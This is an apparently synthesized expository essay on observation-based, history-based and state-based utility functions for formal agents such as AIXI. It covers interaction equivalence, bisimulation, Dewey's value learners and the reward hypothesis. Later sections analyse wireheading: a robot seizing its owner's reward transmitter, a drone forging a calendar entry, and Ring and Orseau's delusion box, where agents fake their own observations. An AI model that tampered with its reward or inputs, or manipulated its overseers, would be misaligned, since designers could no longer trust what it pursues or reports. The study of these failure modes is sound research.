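# Observation-based utility versus utility over unobserved world states

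## Agents, hidden states and when two environments count as the same

Observation-based utility and utility over unobserved world states are two ways of specifying what an agent wants. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes, and the dispute is over what an outcome can include. For example, can an agent care whether a lottery ticket in a sealed envelope is a winning one if it will never open the envelope?

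People clearly care about outcomes they may never see. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of a woman in Dominica who donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa. The matter is less simple for a formal agent, which learns about the world only through its observations. As long as the envelope stays shut, a world with a winning ticket and a world with a losing one produce the same observations. A goal that ranks one of these worlds above the other needs some input besides those observations, and it is not obvious where that input would come from.

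We need a few definitions to say exactly when two worlds differ for an agent. Most come from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and receiving feedback.

### The exchange between agent and environment

Time runs in steps. At each step the agent sends one action *a*, out of a finite set of actions, and receives one observation *o*, out of a finite set of observations. The observation is the agent's whole input at that step: a camera frame, a line of text, a reward signal if there is one. The history is everything that has passed in either direction so far:

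h = a₁ o₁ a₂ o₂ … aₜ oₜ

A policy π gives the probability of each next action after every history, written π(a | h). This definition is standard, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses it. An environment *e* gives the probability of each observation, given the history and the latest action, written e(o | h, a). *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) points out that policies and environments are the same kind of mathematical object, with actions and observations swapped.

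The definition lets the environment's behavior depend on the entire past. Under a common simplification, the Markov property, the odds of what happens next depend only on the current situation and not on how the agent got there. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a theory should ideally avoid such restrictions and constrain only the interface, meaning which actions and observations exist.

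It also leaves out any world behind the observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a common comparison for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000 and that plans using a weighted mixture of all environments a program could generate. In this comparison, AIXI interacts with its environment the way a person plays a video game, by watching the screen and pressing buttons. Two games that show the same pictures in response to the same buttons are the same game to that player, even if their code is very different.

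A policy and an environment together fix the probability of every history, by multiplication along it:

P(h | π, e) = π(a₁) · e(o₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁o₁) · e(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) · …

Each factor belongs to either the policy or the environment. Multiplying the environment's factors gives the probability of the observations o₁…oₜ when the agent takes the actions a₁…aₜ. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write this probability with a double bar, as e(o₁…oₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

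Expected utility is the average of the utility function, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If *u* assigns a number to each history of some fixed length, a policy's expected utility is

EU(π) = Σₕ P(h | π, e) · u(h)

An agent that does not know *e* puts its own probabilities in the place of the true ones. Where utility accrues step by step, Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, defines the value of a history recursively:

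v(h) = w · u(h) + maxₐ v(ha), where v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

Here ρ stands for the agent's own probabilities, and *w* is a discount weight that usually shrinks over time so that the total stays finite. The value of a history is the utility collected there plus the value of the best next action, and the value of an action is an average over the observations that might follow.

### Hidden-state models

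A table of odds for every possible history grows exponentially with time, so in practice people describe an environment by positing states. A hidden-state model, usually known as a partially observable Markov decision process or POMDP, has four parts:

- a set of states, which the agent never sees;
- a start state s₀, or odds over several;
- transition odds T(s′ | s, a), the chance of moving from state *s* to state *s′* under action *a*;
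- observation odds G(o | s′), the chance that the state just entered produces observation *o*.

In a model of the envelope, one state has a winning ticket inside and another has a losing ticket. The agent sees the same sealed paper in both states after every action except "open".

Every hidden-state model yields exactly one environment. To get the odds of a run of observations, one adds up the probabilities of all the hidden routes that could have produced it:

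e(o₁…oₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ T(s₁ | s₀, a₁) · G(o₁ | s₁) · … · T(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ) · G(oₜ | sₜ)

where the sum runs over all sequences of states s₁ … sₜ. Dividing the figure for *t* steps by the figure for *t* − 1 steps gives the odds of the latest observation. An agent that knows the model can reach the same number by keeping a belief state, its current odds over the hidden states, and updating those odds by Bayes' rule after each observation.

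An environment does not determine a unique model, because the sum discards information about the routes. The simplest example is splitting a state into two copies that behave identically, which changes the model but not the environment.

Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, proves a much more general result. For any finite number of turns, one can replace any POMDP with another in which every transition is deterministic and only the initial state is random, and no agent can tell the two apart through any actions and observations. An environment therefore doesn't determine whether chance operates throughout or only at the start.

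Armstrong's technical note *counterfactuals on pomdp* gives a small example of two models that an agent cannot tell apart. The agent takes one of two actions, and each action leads to one of two results with equal chance. In one model, the chance operates after the action. In the other, one of two equally likely hidden initial states already determines what each action would lead to. Every history has the same probability in both models, but they differ in what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise. In the model with hidden initial states, the result of the action taken determines what the other action would have led to, while in the first model both results of the other action remain equally likely. The agent cannot observe this difference because it takes only one of the actions.

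### Interaction equivalence and bisimulation

Two environments *e* and *e′* are interaction-equivalent if every policy produces the same distribution over histories in both:

P(h | π, e) = P(h | π, e′) for every policy π and every history h

The same term applies to two states, or to two hidden-state models, by way of the environments they yield.

To show that two environments give the same history distribution under every policy, it is enough to check one policy that gives every action some chance after every history. If the distributions match under that policy, dividing its factors out of both sides leaves e(o₁…oₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = e′(o₁…oₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) for every sequence of actions and observations. Multiplying by the factors of any other policy keeps the equation true. So if any policy has different history distributions in the two environments, a policy that picks its actions at random does too.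 *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, by Castro, Panangaden and Precup, works directly with fixed sequences of actions and defines trace equivalence, which is the same relation for hidden-state models whose rewards count among the observations.

Bisimulation is a stricter standard, and it compares states one at a time. According to *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Milner (1980) and Park (1981) invented it for concurrency theory, which deals with processes that run side by side, and Larsen and Skou (1991) were among those who extended it to systems with probabilities. Let R be a relation that sorts states into classes, with two states in the same class when R matches them. R is a bisimulation if any matched states *s* and *t* satisfy two conditions:

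1. G(o | s) = G(o | t) for every observation o;
2. Σ T(s′ | s, a) = Σ T(s′ | t, a), summing over the states s′ in C, for every action a and every class C.

A bisimulation matches two states only if they give the same observations and have the same probabilities of moving into matched states. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation matches them. To compare two models, we pool their states and check whether the start states are bisimilar.

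The definition looks circular, since condition 2 uses the very classes that R is supposed to establish. In a finite model there is a mechanical way through. Begin by grouping together all states that give the same observations, then split any group whose members have different odds of moving into some other group, and repeat until nothing splits. The groups left at the end are the classes of the largest bisimulation. (Asking for the largest matters, because the relation that matches each state only with itself always satisfies both conditions.)

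Bisimilar states are always interaction-equivalent, but interaction-equivalent states need not be bisimilar, and one coin is enough to see why.

### The early coin and the late coin

A machine contains a coin and has a screen. At each step the agent calls "heads" or "tails", and the calls have no effect on the machine. The screen is blank after the first call. After the second call and every later one, it shows the same face of the coin.

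In the early-coin model, the coin lands out of sight at step 1. The machine moves from its start state to state H or state T, with probability ½ each, and both states produce a blank screen. At step 2, H always leads to "heads shown" and T always leads to "tails shown".

In the late-coin model, the machine moves with certainty at step 1 from its start state to a single undecided state, U, which also produces a blank screen. The coin lands at step 2, the same step at which the screen shows the result. U then moves to "heads shown" or "tails shown" with probability ½ each.

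Now take any policy π and any two calls, and compute the probability of the history in which the screen ends up showing heads. The early coin has two hidden routes to consider, one through H and one through T, and the route through T never ends in heads:

P(a₁, blank, a₂, heads) = π(a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁, blank) · (½ · 1 + ½ · 0)

The late coin has one route, through U:

P(a₁, blank, a₂, heads) = π(a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁, blank) · (1 · ½)

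Both equal half the probability of the calls. The same holds for tails by symmetry, and all other two-step histories have probability zero in both models. From step 3 on, the machine is in "heads shown" or "tails shown" in both models, so longer histories also have the same probability in each, and the two models are interaction-equivalent.

To put numbers on it, suppose the agent first calls heads with probability 0.6 and then repeats its first call with probability 0.9.

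| Calls | Probability of the calls | Heads shown, early coin | Heads shown, late coin | Tails shown, early coin | Tails shown, late coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| heads, tails | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| tails, tails | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| tails, heads | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

No other policy does better, because the agent's second call can depend only on its first call and a blank screen. In the early-coin model the coin has already landed by then, but the agent has received no information about it.

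Bisimulation still distinguishes the two models. When their states are pooled, "heads shown" and "tails shown" fall into different classes because they give different observations. H, T and U all give a blank screen, so they satisfy condition 1. Condition 2 separates them because the probability of moving into "heads shown" is 1 from H, 0 from T and ½ from U. The undecided state U therefore matches neither H nor T, and no other state in the early-coin model could match it. The early start state moves into the class of H with probability ½, while the late start state does so with probability 0. The start states are not bisimilar, so the models are not bisimilar either.

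Castro and colleagues use the same pattern in a counterexample with rewards in place of coin faces. One state branches immediately and the other branches a step later. Each possible sequence of rewards has probability ½ from either state, but the two states are not bisimilar. This is because bisimulation depends on when the outcome is settled, while interaction equivalence depends only on what is eventually observed. The two standards agree if one compares the agent's belief states in a suitable way instead of the hidden states. In the coin example, an agent that gives H and T even odds makes exactly the predictions that follow from U.

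### Three kinds of utility function

An observation-based utility takes the sequence of observations as its only input. An agent at the coin machine might get utility 1 if the screen shows heads and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is ½ whether it calls heads or tails. The "goal-seeking agent" that Hibbard takes from Orseau and Ring has this kind of utility, which is 1 at the moment its observations meet some criterion and 0 at all other times.

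A history-based utility function takes the whole history as input, including the agent's own actions. Suppose the agent gets 1 if its second call agrees with the face on the screen. No function of the observations alone can express this goal, because it must give "blank, then heads" the same number whether the agent called heads or tails. Under the policy in the table, expected utility is the chance of calling heads and seeing heads (0.27 + 0.02) plus the chance of calling tails and seeing tails (0.03 + 0.18), or 0.5. In *Value Under Ignorance*, Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI from summed rewards to utility functions of this kind, with a continuity condition so that a best policy exists.

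Two interaction-equivalent environments assign every history the same probability under every policy. Expected utility is the sum over histories of each history's probability times its utility, so any history-based or observation-based utility has the same expected value in both environments under a given policy. An agent with such a goal therefore has no reason to act differently in the early-coin model than in the late-coin model, or to wonder which one it is in.

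A state-based utility takes the hidden states of some model of the world. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use chess as their example: utility 1 for winning positions on the board and −1 for losing ones. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

V(a) = Σₛ B(s | a) · u(s)

where B(s | a) is its probability that action *a* leads to state *s*. What the agent will observe appears nowhere in the formula. If some action left the board lost but made the agent's sensor report a win, the state-based utility would be −1, while an agent that maximized the reported result would score 1. The envelope works the same way. A state-based utility can assign 1 to every state in which the ticket wins, opened or not.

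A drawback of state-based utility is that it must be defined on the states of a particular hidden-state model, because the environment itself does not specify any. Two models of the same environment may have different states, so a goal that makes sense in one may not apply in the other. For example, "the coin should already lie heads while the screen is blank" describes a state in the early-coin model but none in the late-coin model.

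### The question and four answers

By interacting with the world, an agent can therefore learn at most which environment it faces, up to interaction equivalence, and not which hidden-state model underlies that environment. Can such an agent value anything beyond what it observes, and if so, how detailed a description of the world must it adopt to do so?

On one view, an agent's goals are about its own history, so a lottery ticket in an unopened envelope matters only through what the agent has done and seen. Hibbard proposes that the agent learn a model from its history and compute utility from the model's internal states, so the ticket can matter once the model includes it. Kosoy holds that goals should concern what an experiment would reveal. A goal about whether the ticket is a winner qualifies, because opening the envelope would settle that, even if the agent never opens it. The most permissive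 view allows goals about facts that no experiment could reveal, such as whether the ticket was a winner if the envelope burned, unopened and without a trace, before the agent first acted.

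## The view that goals are about the agent's own history

The most restrictive of the four answers is that an agent can only have goals about its own history. Most of reinforcement learning works this way by default.

The case for the view starts from the fact that an agent has access only to its own history. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, reason that if an agent receives only a stream of observations, its wants must show up as ways of steering what it observes. Its choices can also depend only on its history, because that is a policy's only input. If two worlds have produced the same history so far, the agent treats them the same way, however much their unobserved states differ.

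Learning has the same limit. Suppose an agent at the coin machine starts out thinking the early-coin model three times as likely as the late-coin model. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two models gave to the history:

P(early | h) / P(late | h) = P(early) / P(late) × P(h | π, early) / P(h | π, late)

The models are interaction-equivalent, so the last fraction is 1 for every history that can occur, and the odds stay at three to one. If the agent's goal depended on which model is right, it would depend on starting odds that no experience could correct.

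A goal about histories is also easier to write down than a state-based utility, because the designer needs only a list of possible actions and observations, not a set of hidden states.

### AIXI

AIXI is the model case of an agent whose goal concerns only its own history. Its predictions come from its weighted mixture of environments:

ξ(o₁…oₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σₑ 2^(−K(e)) · e(o₁…oₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

Here K(e) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment *e*. An environment whose program is three bits longer than another's starts with an eighth of the other's weight, but experience can reverse their ranking. If the simpler environment gives each observation a probability of ½ and the other predicts every observation with certainty, four observations divide the simpler one's relative weight by 16, which changes the odds from 8 to 1 in its favor to 2 to 1 against it.

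AIXI then picks the action aₖ with the highest value of

Σ max Σ … max Σ [r(oₖ) + … + r(oₘ)] · ξ(o₁…oₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

The formula alternates between summing over possible next observations and maximizing over the agent's later actions, up to the last step *m*. Mennen's *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) presents the formula with *r* as a function that extracts a reward from an observation. AIXI's goal is therefore an observation-based utility, the sum of the rewards extracted from its observations.

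No computer can run AIXI. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it as a formal definition rather than an algorithm, because a program could only approach its choices in the limit. AIXI does at least show that a goal about inputs is coherent. A reader's comment under Millidge's *AGI will have learnt utility functions* (2023) uses it as an example of a stable agent whose utility depends on its sensor inputs and not on the things in the world they usually track.

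### Dewey's alternatives to reward

That stability was one of Daniel Dewey's concerns. In *Learning what to value* (Dewey, 2011), he argues against building very intelligent agents as reward maximizers. The reward comes from outside the agent, usually from people who give it when they like what the agent has done. A reward maximizer pursues the reward itself, so it will predict the behavior of whoever provides it and may manipulate them.

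Suppose a robot's owner sends it a reward of 1 at each step when she finds the floor clean, and the robot can earn a total of 90 over 100 steps by cleaning. If it could take her transmitter in five steps and then reward itself at each of the other 95, it would earn more that way. The owner meant the reward to indicate a clean floor, but a capable enough agent has reason to get the reward without cleaning.

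Dewey's first alternative is the observation-utility maximizer. It replaces the sum of rewards with a fixed utility function *U* of the whole history, and picks the action *a* with the highest value of

Σₕ P(h | past, a) · U(h)

where *h* runs over complete histories that begin with the past and the action *a*. Despite the name, *U* may take the agent's own actions into account, so this is a history-based utility. If *U* counts the camera frames that show a clean floor, stealing the transmitter gains the robot nothing. (Holding a picture of a clean floor in front of the camera would, and Ring and Orseau's delusion box turns that weakness into a formal problem.)

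In a newsgroup thread that Tyler (2011) started under the title *Learning What to Value*, Curt Welch argued that this does not really differ from maximizing reward. He said that any machine that maximizes *U* must contain hardware that calculates *U*, and that the rest of the machine has the same relation to that hardware as a reward maximizer has to its source of reward, so it could tamper with the calculation. Dewey replied that the agent uses its current *U* to judge possible futures. A future in which it has rewired itself to output a huge number does not score well by the current *U*, unless *U* values rewiring.

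Dewey is right about the agent in the formula. Welch's point is about a physical machine, and the formula assumes that the machine will keep computing it. Tyler took a position between the two. He thought that putting the evaluation inside the agent lets designers wire in the goal directly, so the agent doesn't have to infer it from a reward signal, but he still expected such systems to tamper with themselves unless their designers took special care.

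Writing down a good *U* by hand is very hard, so Dewey's second alternative is the value learner, which is uncertain about which utility function is the right one. It picks the action with the highest value of

Σₕ P₁(h | past, a) · Σ_U P₂(U | h) · U(h)

P₁ predicts histories, and P₂ gives the probability that *U* is the right utility function given the history *h*. The agent judges each possible future by the utility functions that would seem right if that future happened.

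*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that delivers a sandwich either to your home or to your workplace, depending on where you are. Suppose the two places are equally likely and a sandwich in the right place is worth 1. A drone that leaves without checking has an expected utility of ½. A drone that first reads your calendar has an expected utility of 1, because in each possible future it delivers to the place where the calendar indicates you are. A value learner therefore has a reason to find out what it should value.

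The drone may also have a reason to interfere with the answer. Suppose the flight to your workplace is long and a cold sandwich is worth only 0.6. Reading the calendar is now worth ½ · 1 + ½ · 0.6 = 0.8. If a calendar entry counts as proof under P₂ no matter who wrote it, the drone can write "at home" in the calendar, fly there and score 1. Under a better P₂, an entry that the history shows the drone wrote would leave the odds even, and this plan would be worth only ½. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when agents that learn their values have such a motive, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that has none.

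A value learner still has a goal about its own history. For any *h*, the inner sum Σ_U P₂(U | h) · U(h) is a single number that depends only on *h*. The value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximizer whose fixed utility function, Ū(h), equals this sum. Dewey adds a way of building the utility function but doesn't change the range of goals the agent can have.

### Any utility over histories, and histories that stop

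Dewey did not prove that every utility function he allowed has a best policy, and some have none. Wyeth and Hutter, in *Value Under Ignorance*, give the example of an agent that receives a single reward of 1 − 1/*t* if it first takes action 1 at step *t*. Waiting one more step always increases the reward slightly, but an agent that waits forever receives nothing.

The continuity condition in Wyeth and Hutter's extension of AIXI rules out such cases. If we look at all the histories that share the first *n* steps of a given infinite history, the best and worst utilities among them must both approach the utility of that history as *n* grows. Discounted reward meets this condition because late steps can change the total only a little. The example doesn't meet it, because an agent that has waited for *n* steps can still end up with nearly 1 or with 0, however large *n* is. They sketch an argument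 that every utility function that meets the condition has an optimal policy.

A second difficulty comes from AIXI's mixture of programs. Some programs produce observations for a while and then nothing more, and no algorithm can exclude them all in advance. The probabilities they assign to the possible next observations add up to less than 1. The missing probability can be read as the chance that the agent dies and its history ends, or as the agent's ignorance about what comes next once the hypothesis stops making predictions.

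Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment shows what the death reading does. There are two actions, 1 and 2, and the reward equals the number of the action. Action 2 also ends the interaction with probability ½ each time, before the reward arrives. The reward at step *t* counts with weight 2⁻ᵗ. An agent that always takes action 1 gets

1 · (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 1

An agent that always takes action 2 gets twice the reward, but is still there to collect it at step *t* with a probability of only 2⁻ᵗ:

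2 · (½ · ½ + ¼ · ¼ + ⅛ · ⅛ + …) = 2 · ⅓ = ⅔

So the agent should choose the safe action. Under the death reading, a history that is cut off is worth only the rewards collected so far, which amounts to a reward of 0 at every later step. An agent whose rewards are all negative then has a reason to seek death. If we flip the sign of both rewards, the values become −1 and −⅔, and the agent prefers the action with the worse reward because it might die.

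On the ignorance reading, the agent considers every way of filling in the missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which assumes the worst of these. The lowest reward in the perilous environment is 1, so even in the worst case action 2 earns at least 1 at every step, plus an extra 1 at each step before the cut-off. Its value is therefore 1 + ⅓ = 4/3. Wyeth and Hutter observe only that the value is greater than ⅔, but a value of 4/3 reverses the ranking of the two policies. A third treatment, Solomonoff's normalization, ignores hypotheses that have stopped predicting and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. This removes the danger from the calculation, and action 2 is worth 2.

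| Treatment of a cut-off history | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The history ends and nothing more counts | 1 | 2/3 |
| The history continues in the worst possible way | 1 | 4/3 |
| The agent ignores the cut-off | 1 | 2 |

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They also say that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, although the pessimistic rule is sometimes easier to approximate by computer.

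This is awkward for the view that goals are only about the agent's history. The agent never observes the end of its history, so it can't learn from experience which row of the table it should have used. Its designer has to decide what a cut-off history is worth, and the natural way to do that is to consider what happens afterwards to the agent or to the world.

### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning usually makes a narrower claim than Wyeth and Hutter's. The reward hypothesis, due to Richard Sutton, holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal that the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what must be true of a goal for this to hold. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories, and prove that a reward which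 depends only on the latest step can express it exactly when the preference satisfies five axioms:

- Completeness: of any two distributions, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
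- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. (This concerns mixtures, unlike the continuity that Wyeth and Hutter require.)
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step *t* in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for expected utility. They guarantee a utility function over histories, and we can convert this function into a reward by making the reward at each step equal to the change in utility. Computing this reward may require remembering the entire history, but the fifth axiom removes that need.

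Some simple goals violate the fifth axiom. One example is the goal of making two different calls at the coin machine. After "heads", an agent with this goal prefers "tails", so by the axiom "tails" must be the better call on its own. After "tails" it prefers "heads", which requires the opposite. No reward based on the latest step alone can express this goal, but a utility function of the history easily can. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another drawback of accepting the hypothesis, which is that it leaves no room for incomparable or incommensurable goals. Justice and mercy may be an example, if neither outranks the other and they are not equally good.

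Bowling and colleagues assume that goals are about histories, so none of this proves that they must be. They also assume that two policies are equally good if they produce the same histories with the same probabilities. They use this second assumption to dismiss an earlier counterexample, in which a goal required a certain action in a state that the agent would never reach. Anyone who thinks that an agent can care about a ticket it never sees will reject the first assumption.

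They loosen this view in one case, which they call the objective case, where the preferences are over the observations of the agent's designer, who may see more than the agent does. A designer who opens the envelope later could reward the agent for a winning ticket. The goal then depends on more than the agent's own observations, but still only on what someone observes, and the agent learns about the ticket from the reward.

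### An agent for every utility function, and the reverse

A draft of Dewey's paper contains a short proof that any agent can be written as an observation-utility maximizer. Let A be a rule that gives the agent's next action after every history. For any history h, let U(h) be 1 if every action in h is the one A would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows A always gets 1, and any policy that might depart from A gets less on average. So following A maximizes expected utility in every environment.

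The proof needs a rule that always gives a definite action. An agent that chooses randomly between two actions gets the average of their values, so randomizing can at best tie with the better action. The proof also needs a utility function that takes the agent's own actions as input. At the coin machine, the agent's calls don't affect the screen, so an observation-based utility gives every policy the same expected value. It therefore can't single out an agent that always calls heads, which Dewey's construction does easily.

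Any definite pattern of behavior fits the form of history-based utility, so nobody can refute the view by pointing to something an agent does. An agent that protects a sealed envelope for years and never opens it, for example, is maximizing some function of its history. For the same reason, knowing that an agent fits the form doesn't help us predict what it will do or judge whether it is safe. Dewey acknowledged in the draft that he could not show that observation-utility maximizers behave in a characteristic way, though he thought reward maximizers do.

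The proof also doesn't show that agents really have goals about their histories. Critics of the draft complained that writing down an agent's utility function requires already knowing what the agent does, and that the function then merely labels those actions with a 1. A defender replied that the result is still a maximizer and behaves like the original agent. Both points are true, but the critics have the stronger argument if a utility function is supposed to explain anything.

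Abel and Ho suggest that the hallmark of goal-directed behavior may be that goals combine with new knowledge. To test for this, experimenters might move the water in a maze and see whether a rat stops going to the old place. If it stops after very little training, they take this as evidence of a goal and not just a habit. Dewey's constructed utility fails this test because following A is optimal whatever the agent believes about its environment. If A goes to the old place, going there remains optimal even after the agent learns that the water has moved, whereas an agent with the goal of reaching water would then go somewhere else.

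### Can an agent maximize the unobserved?

One reader of Dewey's draft defended the view more directly. He wrote on an online forum that Dewey should not stress the word "observation", because it wrongly suggests that an agent might have some way of "maximising the unobserved". He added that all our knowledge of the world comes through our senses.

It does, but an agent can still maximize the probability of something that it will never observe. Suppose an agent has opened a thousand red envelopes, of which 300 held winning tickets, and a thousand blue ones, of which 600 did. It must now keep one more envelope of either color. Nobody will ever open that envelope, and the agent wants it to contain a winning ticket. Using the formula for state-based utility, with 1 for a winning ticket and 0 for a losing one, it gets

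V(red) = 0.3 and V(blue) = 0.6

so it keeps a blue one. This choice depends on nothing except the agent's history, as every choice must. What the agent is trying to bring about is a winning ticket, and the ticket is not part of the history. The reader's argument, like Abel and Ho's, moves from what a choice depends on to what it is about, and the second does not follow from the first.

The argument from learning is harder to answer. The agent assumed that unopened envelopes resemble opened ones. A rival model, in which blue envelopes hold winning tickets only if somebody is going to open them, fits all two thousand observations equally well and predicts the same future histories, so no evidence will ever favor either model. The agent's preference for blue therefore rests partly on assumptions it can't check. AIXI makes assumptions too. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015)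 proves that AIXI can score close to the minimum on a standard measure of intelligence if the measure uses different starting weights from AIXI's own. But unlike the agent's assumption about sealed envelopes, AIXI's predictions can be tested against observations.

A defender of the history view can also accept the choice of blue and describe the goal differently. If every history in which the agent keeps a blue envelope has a utility of 0.6, and every history in which it keeps a red one has a utility of 0.3, a history-based utility leads to the same choice. State-based utilities in general can be rewritten in a similar way, given a model of the world. But the figures 0.6 and 0.3 come from the agent's beliefs about the tickets. A second agent that also wants a winning ticket, but starts out believing the rival model, would need a different function of the history. The history-based description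 therefore turns a disagreement about the facts into a difference in what the agents want.

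## Agents that can fake their own observations

An agent that judges outcomes by its observations can improve its score by changing the world or by changing the observations themselves. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) give a formal agent both options and work out which it would take under four utility functions.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau begin with an agent modeled on AIXI and split its environment in two. An inner environment plays the part of the real world and produces an observation oᵉ at each step. This observation passes through the delusion box, which applies a function *d* to it, and the agent receives only the result:

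o = d(oᵉ)

The agent chooses the function that the box applies to observations. Each action has two parts, a = ⟨d, aᵉ⟩, where *d* is the program the box runs at that step and aᵉ is an act on the inner environment. At first *d* is the identity function, which passes every observation on unchanged. Suppose a cleaning robot's camera is pointing at a dirty floor. The robot can send the box a program that outputs a picture of a clean floor whatever oᵉ is, and at the same step use aᵉ to sweep or do nothing.

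The box stands for any way an agent can interfere with its own input, such as holding a photograph in front of a camera or reprogramming the hardware that delivers a reward. Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment can't read the box's program, so nothing in the world reacts to the faking. The agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough for P(box), the probability it assigns to a box existing, to be as high as each argument requires.

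The four agents all use the recursive value formula given earlier and differ only in their utility functions and discount weights. They consider only deterministic environments, so each candidate environment either agrees with or contradicts the history.

### The reward-seeker

The reward-seeking agent's utility is the reward in its latest observation, a number between 0 and 1. Let r̄ be the average reward per step it expects if a box exists and it leaves the box alone.

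If the agent programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step, it gets 1 per step when the box exists. Even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box, faking is worth at least P(box) per step. If the agent doesn't fake, it gets r̄ when the box exists and at most 1 when it does not, so honesty is worth at most

P(box) · r̄ + (1 − P(box)) · 1 = 1 − P(box) · (1 − r̄)

Faking is better whenever P(box) exceeds this figure, which we can rearrange as

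P(box) > 1 / (2 − r̄)

For an agent with an average reward of 0.5, the threshold for P(box) is 2/3. At P(box) = 0.7, for example, faking is worth at least 0.7 and honesty at most 0.65. An agent that already averages 0.9 has a threshold of about 0.91, because it has less to gain from faking.

These thresholds are upper limits because the calculation assigns honest work the maximum reward in every world without a box. An agent that expects honest work to earn 0.5 per step, with or without a box, would start faking its observations once P(box) passed ½.

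*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves a related result for an agent that knows it can fake. Wireheading means manipulating one's own reward. The proof assumes that faking is possible in every state and always yields a reward of 1, while honest actions yield at most some *r* below 1 on average. An agent that always fakes earns the highest possible total reward. An honest action loses at least 1 − *r* immediately, and no later reward can make up the loss, so faking is optimal at every discount rate.

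The reward is one part of the observation, so the reward-seeker can overwrite it and leave the rest unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason and receive information about the world.

### The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker

For the goal-seeking agent, which gets utility 1 when its observations meet its criterion, each step of delay halves the value of success.

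Suppose three observations would be enough to meet the criterion, but producing them honestly takes ten actions. Faking is then worth at least P(box) · 2⁻³, and honesty is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰. Faking is better once

P(box) > 2⁻¹⁰ / 2⁻³ = 2⁻⁷ = 1/128

This agent will try to fake its goal even if it thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that a box exists, largely because its discount is so steep. If each step of delay reduced the value by only 1 percent, the threshold would be 0.99⁷, or about 0.93. If the honest route also took three steps, this argument would give the agent no reason to fake its goal.

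The prediction-seeking agent gets utility 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It predicts by weighing all the environments that agree with its history, so each wrong prediction rules out environments holding at least half of the remaining weight. If the true environment started with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the agent can make about 100 errors before learning it. But environments with a box may have a combined starting weight of 2⁻¹⁰, in which case the agent can learn that it has a box after about ten errors. It can then program the box to output the same symbol forever and never make another error.

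The benefit of faking observations is limited, because an agent that kept watching the real world would also eventually stop making errors. Still, an agent can avoid up to 90 errors by faking.

Both agents have to replace the observations themselves, not just a reward attached to them. While they fake, they are blind to the world.

### The knowledge-seeker

The knowledge-seeking agent has utility −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total starting weight of the environments that agree with the history *h*. Its utility rises as its history rules out more environments. Only its utility a fixed number of steps ahead counts, so the agent plans to know as much as possible by then.

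Suppose there are eight possible environments with a weight of ⅛ each, and four of them contain a box. Once the agent learns it has a box, ρ(h) is ½ and its utility is −½. If it programs the box to show a clean floor, it would see the same picture in all four remaining environments, so it can't rule any of them out and its utility stays at −½. If it lets the real observations through and they eventually single out the true environment, its utility rises to −⅛.

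The knowledge-seeker's utility depends only on its history and its starting weights, which shows that a goal about an agent's own history need not reward faking. The knowledge-seeker gains nothing from an observation it could already predict, and it can predict whatever it tells the box to show. This doesn't help a designer who wants clean floors, because a knowledge-seeker doesn't prefer clean floors to dirty ones.

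Ring and Orseau argue that an optimal knowledge-seeker, which plans with full knowledge of the true environment but still scores itself by ρ, will not use the box consistently. They only expect the learning version to behave similarly.

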